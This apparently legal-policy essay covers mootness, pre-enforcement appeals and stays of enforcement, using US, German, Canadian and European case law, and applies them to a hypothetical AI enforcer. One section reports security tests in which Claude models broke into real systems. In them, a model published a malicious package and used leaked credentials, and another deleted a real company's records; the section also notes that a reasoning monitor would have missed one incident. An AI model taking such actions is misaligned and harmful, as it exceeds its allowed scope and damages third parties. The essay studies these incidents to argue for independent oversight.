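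A case with a surviving claim for money was never moot, so such a claim isn't strictly an exception. In Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski (2021), a student sued a public college over limits on his speech, and the college then dropped the policy. The Supreme Court let the case continue because he had asked for nominal damages, which can be as little as a dollar. Chief Justice Roberts, the only dissenter, objected that this would turn judges into advice columnists. If he was right about the effect, a framework could prevent most appeals from becoming moot with one clause giving every community a claim to a token sum for wrongful enforcement.

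### German declarations

Other countries have reached a similar result openly, by letting courts rule on official acts that are already over. Under Section 113 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, in the English translation published by the legal information service juris, judges normally cancel an unlawful official act. If officials have already carried it out, the court may also tell them to reverse it and specify how, provided they can. If the act has lapsed or officials have withdrawn it, the court can still declare that it was unlawful, but only for someone with a "justified interest" in the finding.

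German courts have long accepted three such interests: a risk that the authority will do the same thing again, a need to restore one's reputation, and a plan to sue for damages. They disagreed about what else might count until the Federal Administrative Court ruled on a football supporter's case in April 2024. The police had banned him from parts of Dortmund for ten hours on the day of Borussia Dortmund's match against its rival Schalke 04. The ban was too short for any court to give a full judgment before it ended. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern's *Verwaltungsprozessrecht; Polizeirecht* (2024), a summary by the office that represents Bavaria in court, explains that under this ruling, when a measure ends too soon for ordinary review and none of the three interests applies, a court will examine it only if it seriously interfered with a basic right.

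The judges' main reason was that almost any official order restricts someone's freedom. If an order's short duration were enough to justify a ruling, anyone who had ever received a short-lived police order could demand a ruling, and the requirement to show an interest in one would be meaningless. The court reasoned that German administrative courts exist to protect individual rights and have no general duty to supervise officials. Turning away cases that a judgment can no longer affect also leaves more time for people whom a judgment can still help. Possible violations of human dignity always qualify for review, as do intrusions that the constitution allows only with a judge's approval, such as searches of homes.

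The supporter lost because the court considered being kept out of the city centre for a day a minor restriction on his leisure. Poliak (2024), in *Qualifizierter Grundrechtseingriff als Voraussetzung des Fortsetzungsfeststellungsinteresses*, accepts the requirement of a serious interference but thinks the judges applied it badly. The man led the chants for Dortmund's most committed fans, and football was at the centre of his life. Feeding pigeons may seem trivial to most people, Poliak writes, but it can be the main occupation of a ninety-year-old. He wants courts to consider what the activity means to the person, provided the person's account is plausible. This matters a great deal under a framework meant to let communities value different things. A tribunal that relied only on its own sense of what is serious might refuse to hear a community's complaint about losing a practice the judges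 found odd.

The German constitution also limits how far courts can narrow access to review. In December 2024 a chamber of Germany's constitutional court partly upheld a complaint about a journalist imprisoned abroad (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2024). It found that lower courts had plainly violated the guarantee of legal protection by refusing to review whether he had received enough diplomatic help.

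### Canadian discretion

Canadian judges have more freedom to decide moot cases. Under the Supreme Court of Canada's *Borowski v. Canada (Attorney General)* (1989), a court first asks whether a concrete dispute remains. If none does, the case is moot, but the court may decide it anyway after considering whether both sides will still argue it properly, whether it deserves scarce court time, and whether a ruling would take judges outside their role.

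Joseph Borowski himself failed at the second step. He had sued to strike down the parts of the Criminal Code that permitted some abortions, arguing in the end that they violated the rights of the foetus. Before his appeal was heard, the Supreme Court ruled in another case and struck down the whole section containing them, for different reasons. The judges accepted that the lawyers had argued Borowski's appeal as fully as if it were live, but declined to decide it because he now wanted them to interpret the constitution with no law or official act to apply it to. Canadian governments can ask the court for such an opinion, called a reference, and the judges didn't want to let a private citizen do the same.

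Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Newfoundland and Labrador refused to let Kimberley Taylor into the province after her mother died, though it reversed that decision some days later. The province lifted its travel restrictions before her appeal was heard, and the local appeal court dismissed the case as moot. The Supreme Court of Canada decided it anyway in *Taylor v. Newfoundland and Labrador* (2026), almost six years after the refusal. It found that the restrictions had limited her right to move around the country more broadly than the first judge thought, but that the emergency justified them.

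McCarthy Tétrault's *Mootness* (2026), a survey of four other recent appeals, suggests that the second step is hard to predict. Courts heard two of the moot cases and refused two. In British Columbia, judges ruled on an expired order in a labour dispute at the telephone company Telus because the company and its union were likely to face the same question again. In Ontario, judges refused to rule on an expired law that had sent postal workers back to work, although both sides were well represented. A discretionary test lets judges adapt to cases that nobody foresaw, but a community that has just lost its laboratory would have to pay for lawyers and experts before learning whether the tribunal would decide its appeal.

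### What a declaration is worth in the three cases

In the technology case, a declaration that the ban never covered the device may be all the community needs, as long as its engineers can still rebuild it. An American court would probably not consider this case moot, because the ruling would require the enforcer to leave the rebuilt device alone.

The laboratory case fits two of the accepted German interests, since the community has a reputation to restore and may want to claim damages. A more practical reason to want a ruling is that the enforcer may keep its original finding on file. If the AI treats a community's record as evidence when it assesses new suspicions, one false entry about a banned pathogen would make the next ambiguous purchase look worse and could lead to a second wrongful raid. Van had a similar fear, which the Pennsylvania judges could dismiss because future courts would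 start afresh. An AI enforcer would do so only if its designers made it. A declaration should therefore come with an order to correct the record, and the prospect of that order would itself keep the case from being moot.

The settlement case is not moot under the American test as long as anyone could go home. A declaration alone still helps those who have decided to stay away. If the enforcer accused them of contaminating their own ground, a finding that the contamination predated them clears them of endangering their neighbours. A finding that the ground was never dangerous also changes what the land is worth and who may live on it.

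### The objection to advisory opinions

The case against letting a tribunal make declarations when it can grant no other remedy is that courts should not give advice. People with nothing to gain may argue badly, and judges will then make mistakes that bind everyone else. Hearing finished disputes also takes court time away from people who are still waiting for help. And judges who can declare what the rules mean whenever they like become a kind of legislature.

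A community that has lost everything and can't pay for experts might argue its case poorly, though the framework could fund them. Court time is less of a concern here than it was in Dortmund, because German police issue short bans constantly, whereas an AI enforcer should rarely need to destroy something permanently. If there were enough such cases to fill a tribunal's calendar, that would be a strong reason to hear them.

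The concern about judges making law deserves more weight, especially in the technology case, where a ruling on what the ban covers affects communities that took no part in the hearing. But the objection is usually aimed at hypothetical questions, and here the laboratory has already burned. Canada's Federal Court of Appeal recently ruled on a past act of comparable importance, the government's use of emergency powers against protesters. The government revoked the measures on 23 February 2022, according to Canadian Lawyer's *FCA upholds 2024 ruling that Liberal government unreasonably invoked Emergencies Act*. Almost four years later, the Federal Court of Appeal (2026) confirmed that the government had exceeded its legal authority. This was the first use of the Emergencies Act, so the judgment is likely to guide any government that considers using it again.

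A framework could meet most of the objection by limiting the tribunal to actions the enforcer has taken and the community they affected. Within those limits, it could treat any irreversible action as sufficient reason for a ruling. The community would then not have to argue about how serious its loss was, as under the German approach, or face the uncertainty of the Canadian test.

The framework would also have to settle who may ask for the ruling. American courts require a plaintiff to have standing, a personal injury that the court could remedy, and a lack of it can end a case that is not moot. The federal government demolished the East Wing of the White House in October 2025 to make room for a ballroom, and the National Trust for Historic Preservation, a charity, sued that December, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National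 Park Service*. The Supreme Court found in August 2026 that the preservationists had not suffered the direct personal harm needed to sue, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The vote was 5 to 4, and the majority did not decide whether the project was lawful, according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court clears way for Trump White House ballroom* (2026). Under such a strict rule, if an enforcer scattered a town's residents so widely that the community no longer existed, they could still sue over their own homes, but perhaps nobody could sue over the loss of the town.

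## Whether the appeal must come before the act

Courts that dismiss moot appeals are dealing with damage that somebody has already done. A framework could instead make the enforcer wait until the tribunal has ruled. The argument for this has four premises:

1. A right of appeal is a right to have errors corrected.
2. Every enforcer sometimes errs.
3. After an irreversible act, nobody can correct the error.
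4. Whoever grants a right may not make it worthless by its own choice.

If all four premises hold, an irreversible act must wait for the appeal unless a stronger reason, such as an imminent epidemic, justifies acting first. Each premise is open to dispute.

### Are appeals there to correct errors?

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, defended the first premise in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). The losing party often knows whether the court got the case wrong. If appealing costs something and appeal judges can usually recognise a mistake, losing parties will tend to appeal only when the court was wrong. Society can then correct many errors by re-examining a small share of cases, which may be cheaper than making every first decision more careful. If an enforcer acts irreversibly before the appeal, its errors can't be corrected this way.

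Legal systems that give every loser a first appeal, however routine the case, seem to be offering something to the loser. On a rival view, appeals exist mainly to make law. Appeal judges settle what the rules mean and keep lower courts consistent, and the person appealing merely gives them the occasion to do so. Enforcement then need not wait for the appeal, since a ruling can guide other communities just as well after the laboratory has burned. This view fits some courts, such as the US Supreme Court, which largely picks its own cases for their wider importance. But if guidance were the whole purpose, there would be little reason to let the losing party decide whether an appeal goes ahead, because the tribunal could choose the most instructive disputes and ignore the others.

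In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) draw a similar distinction between contesting an automated decision and what they call recourse. Recourse helps someone get a better decision next time, as when a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Contesting means demanding that somebody revoke a decision already taken. After the fire, the laboratory's owners still have recourse of a kind, because they can learn which purchases to avoid in future, but contesting the decision would no longer help them, because revoking it would not undo the fire.

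Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if the people it governs do not accept its authority as rightful. A credible, impartial second look might help win their acceptance, so on this view appeals matter even if the enforcer never errs. But this does not support acting before the appeal. Abiri's second look must come with effective redress, which means repairing the outcome as well as the rule, and a tribunal that reviews a demolition afterwards can repair only the rule.

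### An enforcer that hardly ever errs

A very capable AI might make so few mistakes that waiting for appeals would do more harm than good, but that depends on the number of actions as well as the error rate. Suppose the enforcer takes 10,000 irreversible actions, such as destroying laboratories, and is right 99.9% of the time. Ten of those actions will be wrong. If all ten affected communities could have appealed first, and the tribunal would have recognised nine of the mistakes, only one wrongful action would have gone ahead. To do as well without prior appeals, the enforcer would have to cut its error rate tenfold, to 0.01%.

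The average also understates the chance that a community that appeals is innocent. Suppose the ten innocent communities appeal, along with 200 guilty ones that hope to gain time. About one appeal in 21 then comes from an innocent community, nearly fifty times the rate among all the enforcer's targets. These figures are invented, but the rate should be higher among appeals whenever innocent communities are more likely to appeal than guilty ones.

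AI agents in use today give a more direct reason for doubt. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

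While doing this, the model kept describing its surroundings as simulated. The researchers then showed copies of the same model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such a sign in about 1% of its actions.

The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model settled on its plan, and gave the model stronger evidence that the internet was real. It acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. Telling it explicitly that the host was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route.

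Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a simpler mistake. It recognized that the company it was attacking was real but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The company could have corrected the mistake in one message if anyone had asked.

These models were working on hacking exercises with their usual safeguards off, and an enforcer's designers would presumably train it more carefully. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, although Anthropic is cautious about how far simulations predict behaviour elsewhere. The way the model went wrong is still worrying for enforcement, because once it had begun a course of action, it interpreted new evidence in whatever way let it continue.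 An enforcer that has spent weeks building a case against a laboratory could similarly find a reason to dismiss a late report that the strain is harmless.

Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the researchers reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three steps earlier. A check therefore seems to work best just before the irreversible step. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the setting was simulated. This suggests that a tribunal should look at the underlying evidence as well as the enforcer's account of it.

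### When payment corrects the error

The third premise is too broad because some irreversible acts, like the slaughter of an ordinary dairy herd, cause a loss that payment can largely make up for. The argument should therefore cover only irreversible acts that would leave a serious loss even after payment.

Someone has to decide how far money can compensate a community for losing its town or its research before the act, when nobody yet knows how bad the loss will be. If the enforcer decides this, it can act before the appeal whenever it thinks payment will be enough. That decision needs a separate judge for the same reason that the decision to destroy does.

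### A careful hearing first

The fourth premise resembles an ordinary rule about promises. If a landlord promises departing tenants a week to collect their belongings but burns everything on the first morning, the landlord has broken the promise, even though the tenants can still come back during the week.

A framework could avoid breaking its promise of appeal by openly limiting appeals to actions the enforcer has not yet completed. Communities would know what they were agreeing to, but the enforcer could decide which of its actions were open to appeal by completing the others quickly. It is hard to see why a community that distrusts its neighbours would agree to that.

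A better objection is that a careful hearing before the decision may protect people well enough without an appeal. American lawyers discuss this using *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court considered how much of a hearing the government owes people before it takes something from them. George Eldridge was receiving disability benefits when officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled. They told him their reasons and let him reply in writing, then stopped the payments. He could have a full hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one first.

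The court ruled against him 6 to 2. It weighed three things: the importance of what the person stands to lose; the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. Disability decisions relied mostly on doctors' reports, which the majority thought officials could assess on paper. Anyone who won at the later hearing would also receive all the missed payments.

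That last point limits how far the case supports an AI enforcer that acts before the appeal. The full hearing could come later partly because the government could still correct the mistake. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the same court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, since a person with no other income might have nothing to live on while waiting. Even Eldridge's loss was harder to reverse than the majority's reasoning suggests, because back payments would not by themselves have returned his house. Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that the family had lost the house to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed.

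Under the same three factors, destroying a laboratory calls for a much fuller hearing beforehand. The loss is large, and a hearing could reveal facts that the enforcer's sensors missed. The harm from waiting varies from case to case, and in a real emergency it could outweigh the other two factors.

A hearing before the decision could replace an appeal if someone other than the enforcer conducted it and the community had a proper chance to answer. A hearing conducted by the enforcer would be a weaker substitute, given how Mythos 5 treated evidence against its own plan.

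The community would also need enough information to find the mistake. A common way to explain an automated decision is to state what change in the facts would have changed the result. Huang and Grote found that this works poorly for detecting errors in the underlying data. An enforcer might truthfully explain that it would have left the laboratory alone if the laboratory had bought less growth medium, and the community would still not discover that the enforcer had mislabelled a gene sequence. Huang and Grote suggest letting people choose a limited number of changes to the facts and test them on the system. The community could use such tests to search for the mislabelled sequence, but it would need time to do so before the enforcer destroyed the laboratory.

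### Three removals in Europe

The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in deportation cases. Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives anyone whose Convention rights are violated an effective remedy before a national authority. The Court's leading ruling on timing is *Čonka v. Belgium* (2002). The Čonkas were a Roma family from Slovakia whose asylum claims Belgium had refused. Police in Ghent used a misleading notice to bring them and other Slovak families to the station, detained them, and put them on a flight to Slovakia four days later.

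The family had asked Belgium's highest administrative court to suspend an earlier order to leave. The court had 45 days to reply, but the family had to leave within five. Belgium argued that the family should have used a faster procedure, available day and night. But officials had no legal duty to wait for the result of that procedure. The judges in Strasbourg held that an effective remedy must be able to prevent measures that violate the Convention and "whose effects are potentially irreversible". Officials therefore may not carry out such measures before a national authority has examined them.

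The judgment also rejects the claim that errors are too rare to matter. A court that has discretion over suspension may wrongly refuse it and discover the mistake only when it decides the full case. The judges had no reliable evidence that this risk was negligible. The family put the success rate of urgent applications at 1.36%, while the government put it at 25.22%. Even if the risk were negligible, the Convention gives people a guarantee, and a practice that officials usually follow does not provide one.

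The Article 13 ruling passed by 4 votes to 3. In dissent, Judge Velaers argued that the urgent procedure could stop a flight in practice and that the family faced no danger of ill-treatment in Slovakia. His second point raises the question of whether an act must wait for an appeal only if it threatens grave harm as well as being hard to undo.

*Gebremedhin v. France* (2007) involved a much greater danger. An Eritrean asylum seeker said that he had been tortured at home, and France refused to let him leave the airport zone in Paris. He could ask a judge for an urgent order, but the law allowed officials to remove him before the judge ruled. France replied that in practice officials waited for the ruling. The European Court of Human Rights held that the principle in Čonka obviously applied to him because torture causes irreversible harm. It ruled that a person facing such a risk must have a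 remedy that automatically suspends removal. He won even though France had never sent him back and had by then recognised him as a refugee.

France also said it knew of nobody who had been ill-treated after it turned them away at the border. This is weak evidence, since someone imprisoned in Eritrea is unlikely to be able to inform the French government. An AI enforcer could likewise have no known mistakes if its mistakes destroyed the means of discovering them. In November 2007, after the judgment, France gave asylum seekers held at the border an appeal that suspends their removal. Anafé (2008), an association that helps foreigners at the border, had long demanded this reform.

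The appeal and the removal came closest together in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of De Souza Ribeiro v. France* (2012). Luan de Souza Ribeiro, a Brazilian, had lived in French Guiana with his parents since he was seven. Police stopped him at a road check in January 2007, when he was 18 and had no residence papers. At 3.11 p.m. the next day, he faxed a court in Cayenne, asking it to cancel his removal and to suspend it in the meantime. Officials removed him from the country at 4 p.m. The judge for urgent applications then declared that there was nothing left to suspend because he had already been removed.

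From Brazil, he asked for an order to bring him back. A judge refused because a return would in effect be permanent, and judges hearing urgent applications could order only temporary measures. He paid a smuggler and returned illegally in August. That October, the Cayenne court cancelled the removal order. French law had barred his removal all along because he had lived on French territory since before the age of 13, as he had said in his first fax.

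France argued in Strasbourg that the return of the man it had removed proved the removal had not been irreversible. He answered that nobody should judge the danger by his luck in getting back. His answer seems right. To classify an enforcer's act, the tribunal has to decide, at the time the enforcer proposes it, whether it could prove irreversible. If a scattered town later manages to reassemble, that doesn't show the enforcer was entitled to act before the appeal.

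All 17 judges found a violation of his right to an effective remedy. The Cayenne court had less than an hour, too little time to examine his case, and his later residence permit did not make up for that. They awarded him €3,000 for distress but declined to require automatic suspension of removal in cases about family life. Judge Kalaydjieva agreed with the result but doubted that it would change much. She thought that only a law forbidding removal until a court had had a reasonable chance to consider suspending it would prevent a repeat.

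### Which harms suspend enforcement

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 13 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) collects the rulings for different kinds of harm. Under these rulings, an appeal does not usually have to suspend the act automatically.

| What the person complains of | What Article 13 requires |
|---|---|
| Removal to a real risk of death, torture or inhuman treatment | Automatic suspension |
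| Collective expulsion | Automatic suspension under Čonka, which a later ruling narrowed |
| Removal that interferes with private or family life | No automatic suspension, but a real chance of independent review |
| Practical arrangements for a deportation | A later remedy is enough |
| A ban on a radio broadcaster | A court's power to suspend the ban may be enough |
| Limited disclosure of medical records between public authorities | A later claim for damages or a prosecution is enough |
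| Refusal to permit a public event | A ruling after the planned date is too late |

In the later ruling on collective expulsion, *Khlaifia v. Italy* (2016), the European Court of Human Rights held that the lack of automatic suspension does not by itself violate Article 13 if the people expelled allege no real risk of death or ill-treatment in the destination country. This largely adopts the point Velaers made in dissent. States still face complaints about such risks. The Court's list of judgments, *Article 13*, includes a 2025 case in which a Turkish national of Kurdish ethnicity challenged his removal from Croatia without a remedy that automatically suspended it.

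The judges seem to consider how grave the harm is and how much a later remedy would still be worth. Irreversibility alone doesn't explain the decisions in this table. Officials can't forget medical records they have read, yet a later remedy was enough because the disclosure was limited and the officials had to keep the records confidential. Cancelling a march may do no lasting physical harm, but permission that arrives after the date is useless to the marchers.

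The treatment of family life is the hardest part to defend. De Souza Ribeiro noted that in child abduction cases, the same court accepts that the mere passage of time can irreparably damage a child's relationship with a parent. Automatically suspending removal in all family life cases would delay many lawful removals, which may explain the judges' reluctance. But if officials wrongly separate a family for years, no later ruling can give them back that time.

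A framework that copied these rules would protect the three communities unevenly. Moving a town resembles collective expulsion, but after *Khlaifia* the townspeople might get automatic suspension only if their destination was dangerous. In the laboratory and device cases, the framework would probably guarantee only a real chance of review. Since permanent destruction should be rare, a framework could go further and suspend every act that would leave a serious loss even after compensation. The suspension would not have to last through every possible appeal, because the European rulings require only one level of review with suspensive effect, even in asylum cases.

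### An interim order that came too late

France complied when the Strasbourg judges asked it not to remove Gebremedhin for the time being, which is partly why he was still there when he received refugee status. In 2001, the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, had to rule in *LaGrand (Germany v. United States)* on what happens when a state does not comply.

Karl and Walter LaGrand were German brothers whom an Arizona court had sentenced to death for killing a bank manager during an attempted robbery. A treaty required the authorities to tell the brothers that they could ask the German consulate for help, but the authorities failed to do so. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany brought a case to the International Court of Justice on 2 March, the day before Walter was due to be executed. On 3 March the court ordered the United States to take all measures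 at its disposal to keep him alive until it had decided the case, but Arizona executed him that same day.

American government lawyers had argued that such interim orders were not binding. The court's founding statute left room for doubt, since it describes a power to "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken". The court held that its interim orders are binding and, by 13 votes to 2, that the United States had breached this one. It reasoned that the power exists to preserve each side's rights until the final judgment, and that orders states could ignore would defeat this purpose. This reasoning is close to the fourth premise, because under it a state that accepts a court's authority to decide a dispute may not destroy the subject of the dispute while the court is deciding.

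The judges also acknowledged that the United States had only hours to act, because Germany had applied so late. Their ruling came too late to help Walter LaGrand, but it settled the point for later cases. An AI enforcer's designers could reduce the dependence on obedience by preventing a destructive command from running until the tribunal releases it. The default would then favour the community if the tribunal's order arrived late or not at all.

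## Suspending enforcement while an appeal is heard

A right to appeal before an irreversible act is worth little if the enforcer may act before the tribunal decides. Under automatic suspension, filing the appeal is enough to pause enforcement. Where suspension is not automatic, the person appealing must also ask for a stay, a separate order that suspends enforcement until the tribunal decides, and give reasons for it.

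### Who has to ask

In Germany, objecting to an official order, or suing to have it cancelled, normally suspends it under section 80 of the Code of Administrative Court Procedure. The section makes exceptions for taxes, which stay payable, and urgent police orders, which take effect at once. Other statutes add more exceptions, including one for building permits, so a neighbour's objection does not stop construction. An authority can also order immediate enforcement in a particular case, but it generally has to explain in writing why the matter can't wait. The person affected may then ask a court to restore the suspension, and the judges consider both the likely result of the challenge and what each side stands to lose.

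English planning law works similarly. A council that finds a breach of planning control can issue an enforcement notice, which may require demolition. The notice can't take effect for at least 28 days, and an appeal lodged in that time delays it until the appeal is over. If the matter is urgent, the council can add a stop notice, which bans the disputed activity in the meantime but can't bring the demolition forward. If the appeal succeeds on certain grounds, the council may have to pay for losses the stop notice caused.

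In France, by contrast, officials may enforce a decision while someone challenges it, unless a statute provides otherwise or a judge suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the applicant must show urgency and raise a serious doubt about whether the decision is lawful. Urgency doesn't require irreparable harm, since the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, accepted in 2001 that a purely financial loss can be grave and immediate enough. But a request usually doesn't stop enforcement until a judge grants it, so officials were able to remove Luan de Souza Ribeiro from French Guiana 49 minutes after he faxed his request to the court.

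US federal courts also generally require the applicant to ask for a stay, but Congress has made some stays automatic. A bankruptcy petition halts most action against the debtor's property, and until the late 1990s an appeal against deportation halted the deportation. Congress repealed the deportation rule in 1996 to speed up removals, so the government may now deport people while their appeals are pending unless a court grants a stay.

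The default matters most for people who do nothing. *Justice on the Fly* (Marouf, Kagan and Gill, 2014) examined American deportation appeals after the change. In its random samples, 89 people won their appeals, and 43 of them had never asked for a stay. People with lawyers were not clearly more or less likely to ask. Some of the 43 may already have been abroad or been assured that they would not be deported yet, but the researchers doubted that this explained so many cases. A framework that suspends enforcement only on request would probably leave some innocent communities unprotected because they did not ask.

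### The four factors

American judges decide these requests with a test that the Supreme Court applied to deportation in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken had sought asylum from Cameroon, where he said the authorities had twice detained and beaten him for protesting against the government. An appeals court refused him a stay in one sentence. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider using four factors:

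1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that the appeal is likely to succeed;
2. whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
4. where the public interest lies.

The applicant must show that the circumstances justify a stay. The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility is not enough for either. The last two merge in deportation cases because the opposing party is the government. The justices also held that deportation is not irreparable harm in itself, relying partly on the government's mistaken assurance that it had a procedure for bringing back people who won their appeals.

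When the case returned to the appeals court, the government agreed not to deport Nken while it was pending. The court, which had earlier refused to stay his deportation, then ruled in his favor because officials had not properly considered new evidence of the danger he faced in Cameroon.

The Supreme Court left open whether a very strong showing on one factor can make up for a weaker showing on another. When Marouf and colleagues wrote, four of the regional appeals courts (circuits) allowed this, an approach lawyers call the sliding scale. The Ninth Circuit accepts a "substantial case" in place of a likely win if the balance of hardship tips sharply towards the applicant. Three other circuits took the factors in sequence and refused a stay to anyone who failed the first, however severe the harm. The remaining circuits were unclear or seemed to be moving towards this stricter approach.

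The dispute is partly about how to read another Supreme Court case, *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), which concerned the navy's use of sonar off California. The court held that someone seeking an early injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, even if their case is strong. Some judges concluded that every factor now has its own fixed threshold. Others replied that *Winter* involved weak evidence of harm, and that the court had not decided how strong the legal case must be when the harm is both likely and grave. In *Nken*, Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote separately that courts may not drop one requirement just because an applicant easily meets another. That is compatible with a sliding scale as long as applicants must meet a minimum on each factor.

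The party that wants an order suspended bears the burden of justifying the suspension, and sometimes that party is the enforcer. In the Ninth Circuit's *A.M.A.S. v. Mullin* (2026), the government had deported an Egyptian man to Equatorial Guinea because an immigration judge had found that he would probably face torture in Egypt. A district judge ordered his return so that he could contest the choice of country, and the government asked for a stay of that order. The appeals court granted the stay on 20 November 2026. It listed the four factors but didn't explain how they applied. Judge Susan Graber dissented from most of the order and wrote that guards in Equatorial Guinea had repeatedly beaten the man. According to Law360's *Justices Allow Third-Country Removals To Resume, For Now*, the Supreme Court has also let the government resume sending people to countries other than their own while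 it reviews whether the practice is lawful.

If an AI enforcer removed a town's residents and then lost the first hearing, a stay of the tribunal's order to let them return would keep them away while the enforcer appealed. If suspension is meant to protect the people facing enforcement, a framework should therefore make it harder to suspend their return than to suspend their removal.

### Weighing the two mistakes

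A tribunal deciding on a stay can make two mistakes. It can let wrongful enforcement go ahead, or it can delay enforcement that was justified. The legal scholar John Leubsdorf proposed in 1978 that judges should choose whichever course is expected to cause less irreparable loss. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, turned this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Adapted to an AI enforcer, the rule is to suspend enforcement if

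p × W > (1 − p) × D

where p is the chance that the enforcement order is wrong, W is the loss if the enforcer carries out a wrongful order, and D is the loss from delaying a rightful one. The left side is the expected cost of going ahead. The order is wrong with probability p, and the community then loses W. The right side is the expected cost of waiting, because a delay does harm only if the order was right, which has probability 1 − p. Both losses should leave out whatever a later remedy could make good. If the tribunal can fully compensate for a destroyed building but not for the vaccine strains inside, only the strains belong in W.

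Suppose there is a 5% chance that the laboratory is innocent, and that destroying an innocent laboratory would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Going ahead has an expected loss of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 units. If delaying the demolition of a guilty laboratory would cause a loss of 20 units, waiting has an expected loss of 0.95 × 20, or 19 units, and the tribunal should suspend the demolition. If that delay would cause a loss of 100 units, waiting has an expected loss of 95 units, and the demolition should go ahead. The two expected losses are equal when the loss from delay is about 53 units.

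D is itself an average over what might happen during the appeal. If a guilty laboratory could cause an epidemic costing 10,000 units, a 1% chance of that before the ruling makes D equal to 100, while a 0.2% chance makes it 20. So the decision to destroy the laboratory may depend on a difference of less than one percentage point in a risk that nobody can measure precisely. It also depends on how fast the tribunal works. If each month of delay costs 10 units, a tribunal that rules within five months should suspend the demolition, and one that takes a year should not. A slow tribunal makes the case for acting first stronger. (The arithmetic would also change if the enforcer could seal the laboratory instead of destroying it.)

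The formula is closer to the sliding scale than to the strict test, because a large W can make up for a small p. A court applying the strict test would refuse the laboratory's request at 5% without considering what the laboratory stood to lose. A court using the sliding scale might also refuse it, because a 5% chance may not amount to a substantial case. Judges have reason to require a minimum chance, since almost any applicant can describe a catastrophic loss, and if W is large enough, the formula supports suspension even when p is tiny.

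Judge Luther Swygert, who dissented in Posner's case, objected that the formula would encourage lawyers to use calculations to make their arguments look exact. His objection is fair, since the numbers for the laboratory are invented and real ones would be guesses. The formula still helps identify which disagreement matters most to the decision. If the enforcer and the community agree that p is between 2% and 10% but their estimates of D differ a hundredfold, the tribunal should spend its time on the danger of delay.

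### What happened in 1,646 appeals

Justice Kennedy complained in *Nken* that nobody had told the court how often judges granted stays, or how often the people who got them went on to win. To find out, Marouf and colleagues examined the dockets of 1,646 deportation cases filed after the ruling, in all eleven circuits that hear them. They excluded the Second Circuit from their grant rates because the government there informally agrees not to deport anyone whose stay request is pending.

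The other circuits granted 26% of requests, ranging from 4% in the Fifth to 63% in the Ninth. Doctrine explained much of the difference. In their introduction, Marouf and colleagues report grant rates of 53% for flexible circuits and 11% for strict ones, though their later comparison puts the averages at about 50% and 14%.

More troublingly, courts had refused a stay in 39 (48%) of the 82 successful appeals where one was requested. For asylum and torture claims, they had refused it in 15 of 34. The study counts any case sent back to the immigration authorities for another look as a win, so not all the winners had proved that they could remain in the country. Refusing a stay to an eventual winner is also not always a legal error, since likely success is only one of four factors. But in asylum and torture cases, the strength of the claim and the risk of irreparable harm largely depend on the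 same facts, so the other factors can't explain many of these refusals.

| | Flexible circuits | Strict circuits | Strict and undecided circuits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual winners refused a stay | 27% | 57% | 67% |
| Eventual losers given a stay | 46% | 10% | 12% |

The flexible circuits granted stays to a far larger share of the people who went on to win their appeals, but also to nearly half of those who lost. Judging from the study's figures, if these circuits had used the rates in the last column, roughly 16 more winners would have gone without a stay and roughly 105 fewer losers would have received one. That is between six and seven additional stays for people who lost for each additional winner protected. The tradeoff is worthwhile if wrongly deporting someone is more than seven times as bad as delaying a justified deportation. The estimate assumes that the circuits hear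 similar cases, which they may not, and it is based on only 83 successful appeals.

Differences in doctrine did not fully explain the results. The Third Circuit rejected the sliding scale, yet it granted stays to all seven eventual winners in its sample and to only 15% of losers. The Ninth Circuit granted most requests for stays but denied them to 47% of eventual winners. Seven cases are too few to show that the Third Circuit had a better method, but the Ninth Circuit's record suggests that granting more stays is not enough if judges can't tell which appeals are strong.

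The harm done by the extra stays depends on how long they last. *Buying Time?*, a companion article by the same three researchers, examined delay. As Marouf and colleagues summarise the results, only the Second and Sixth Circuits took a year or more on average to finish an immigration appeal. Several others, including the Ninth, dismissed many flawed appeals within six months, and the researchers concluded that stays were not the cause of the system's delays. These figures are more than a decade old, and federal appeals against agencies now typically take over a year, so a stay in a hopeless case probably does more harm than it did then.

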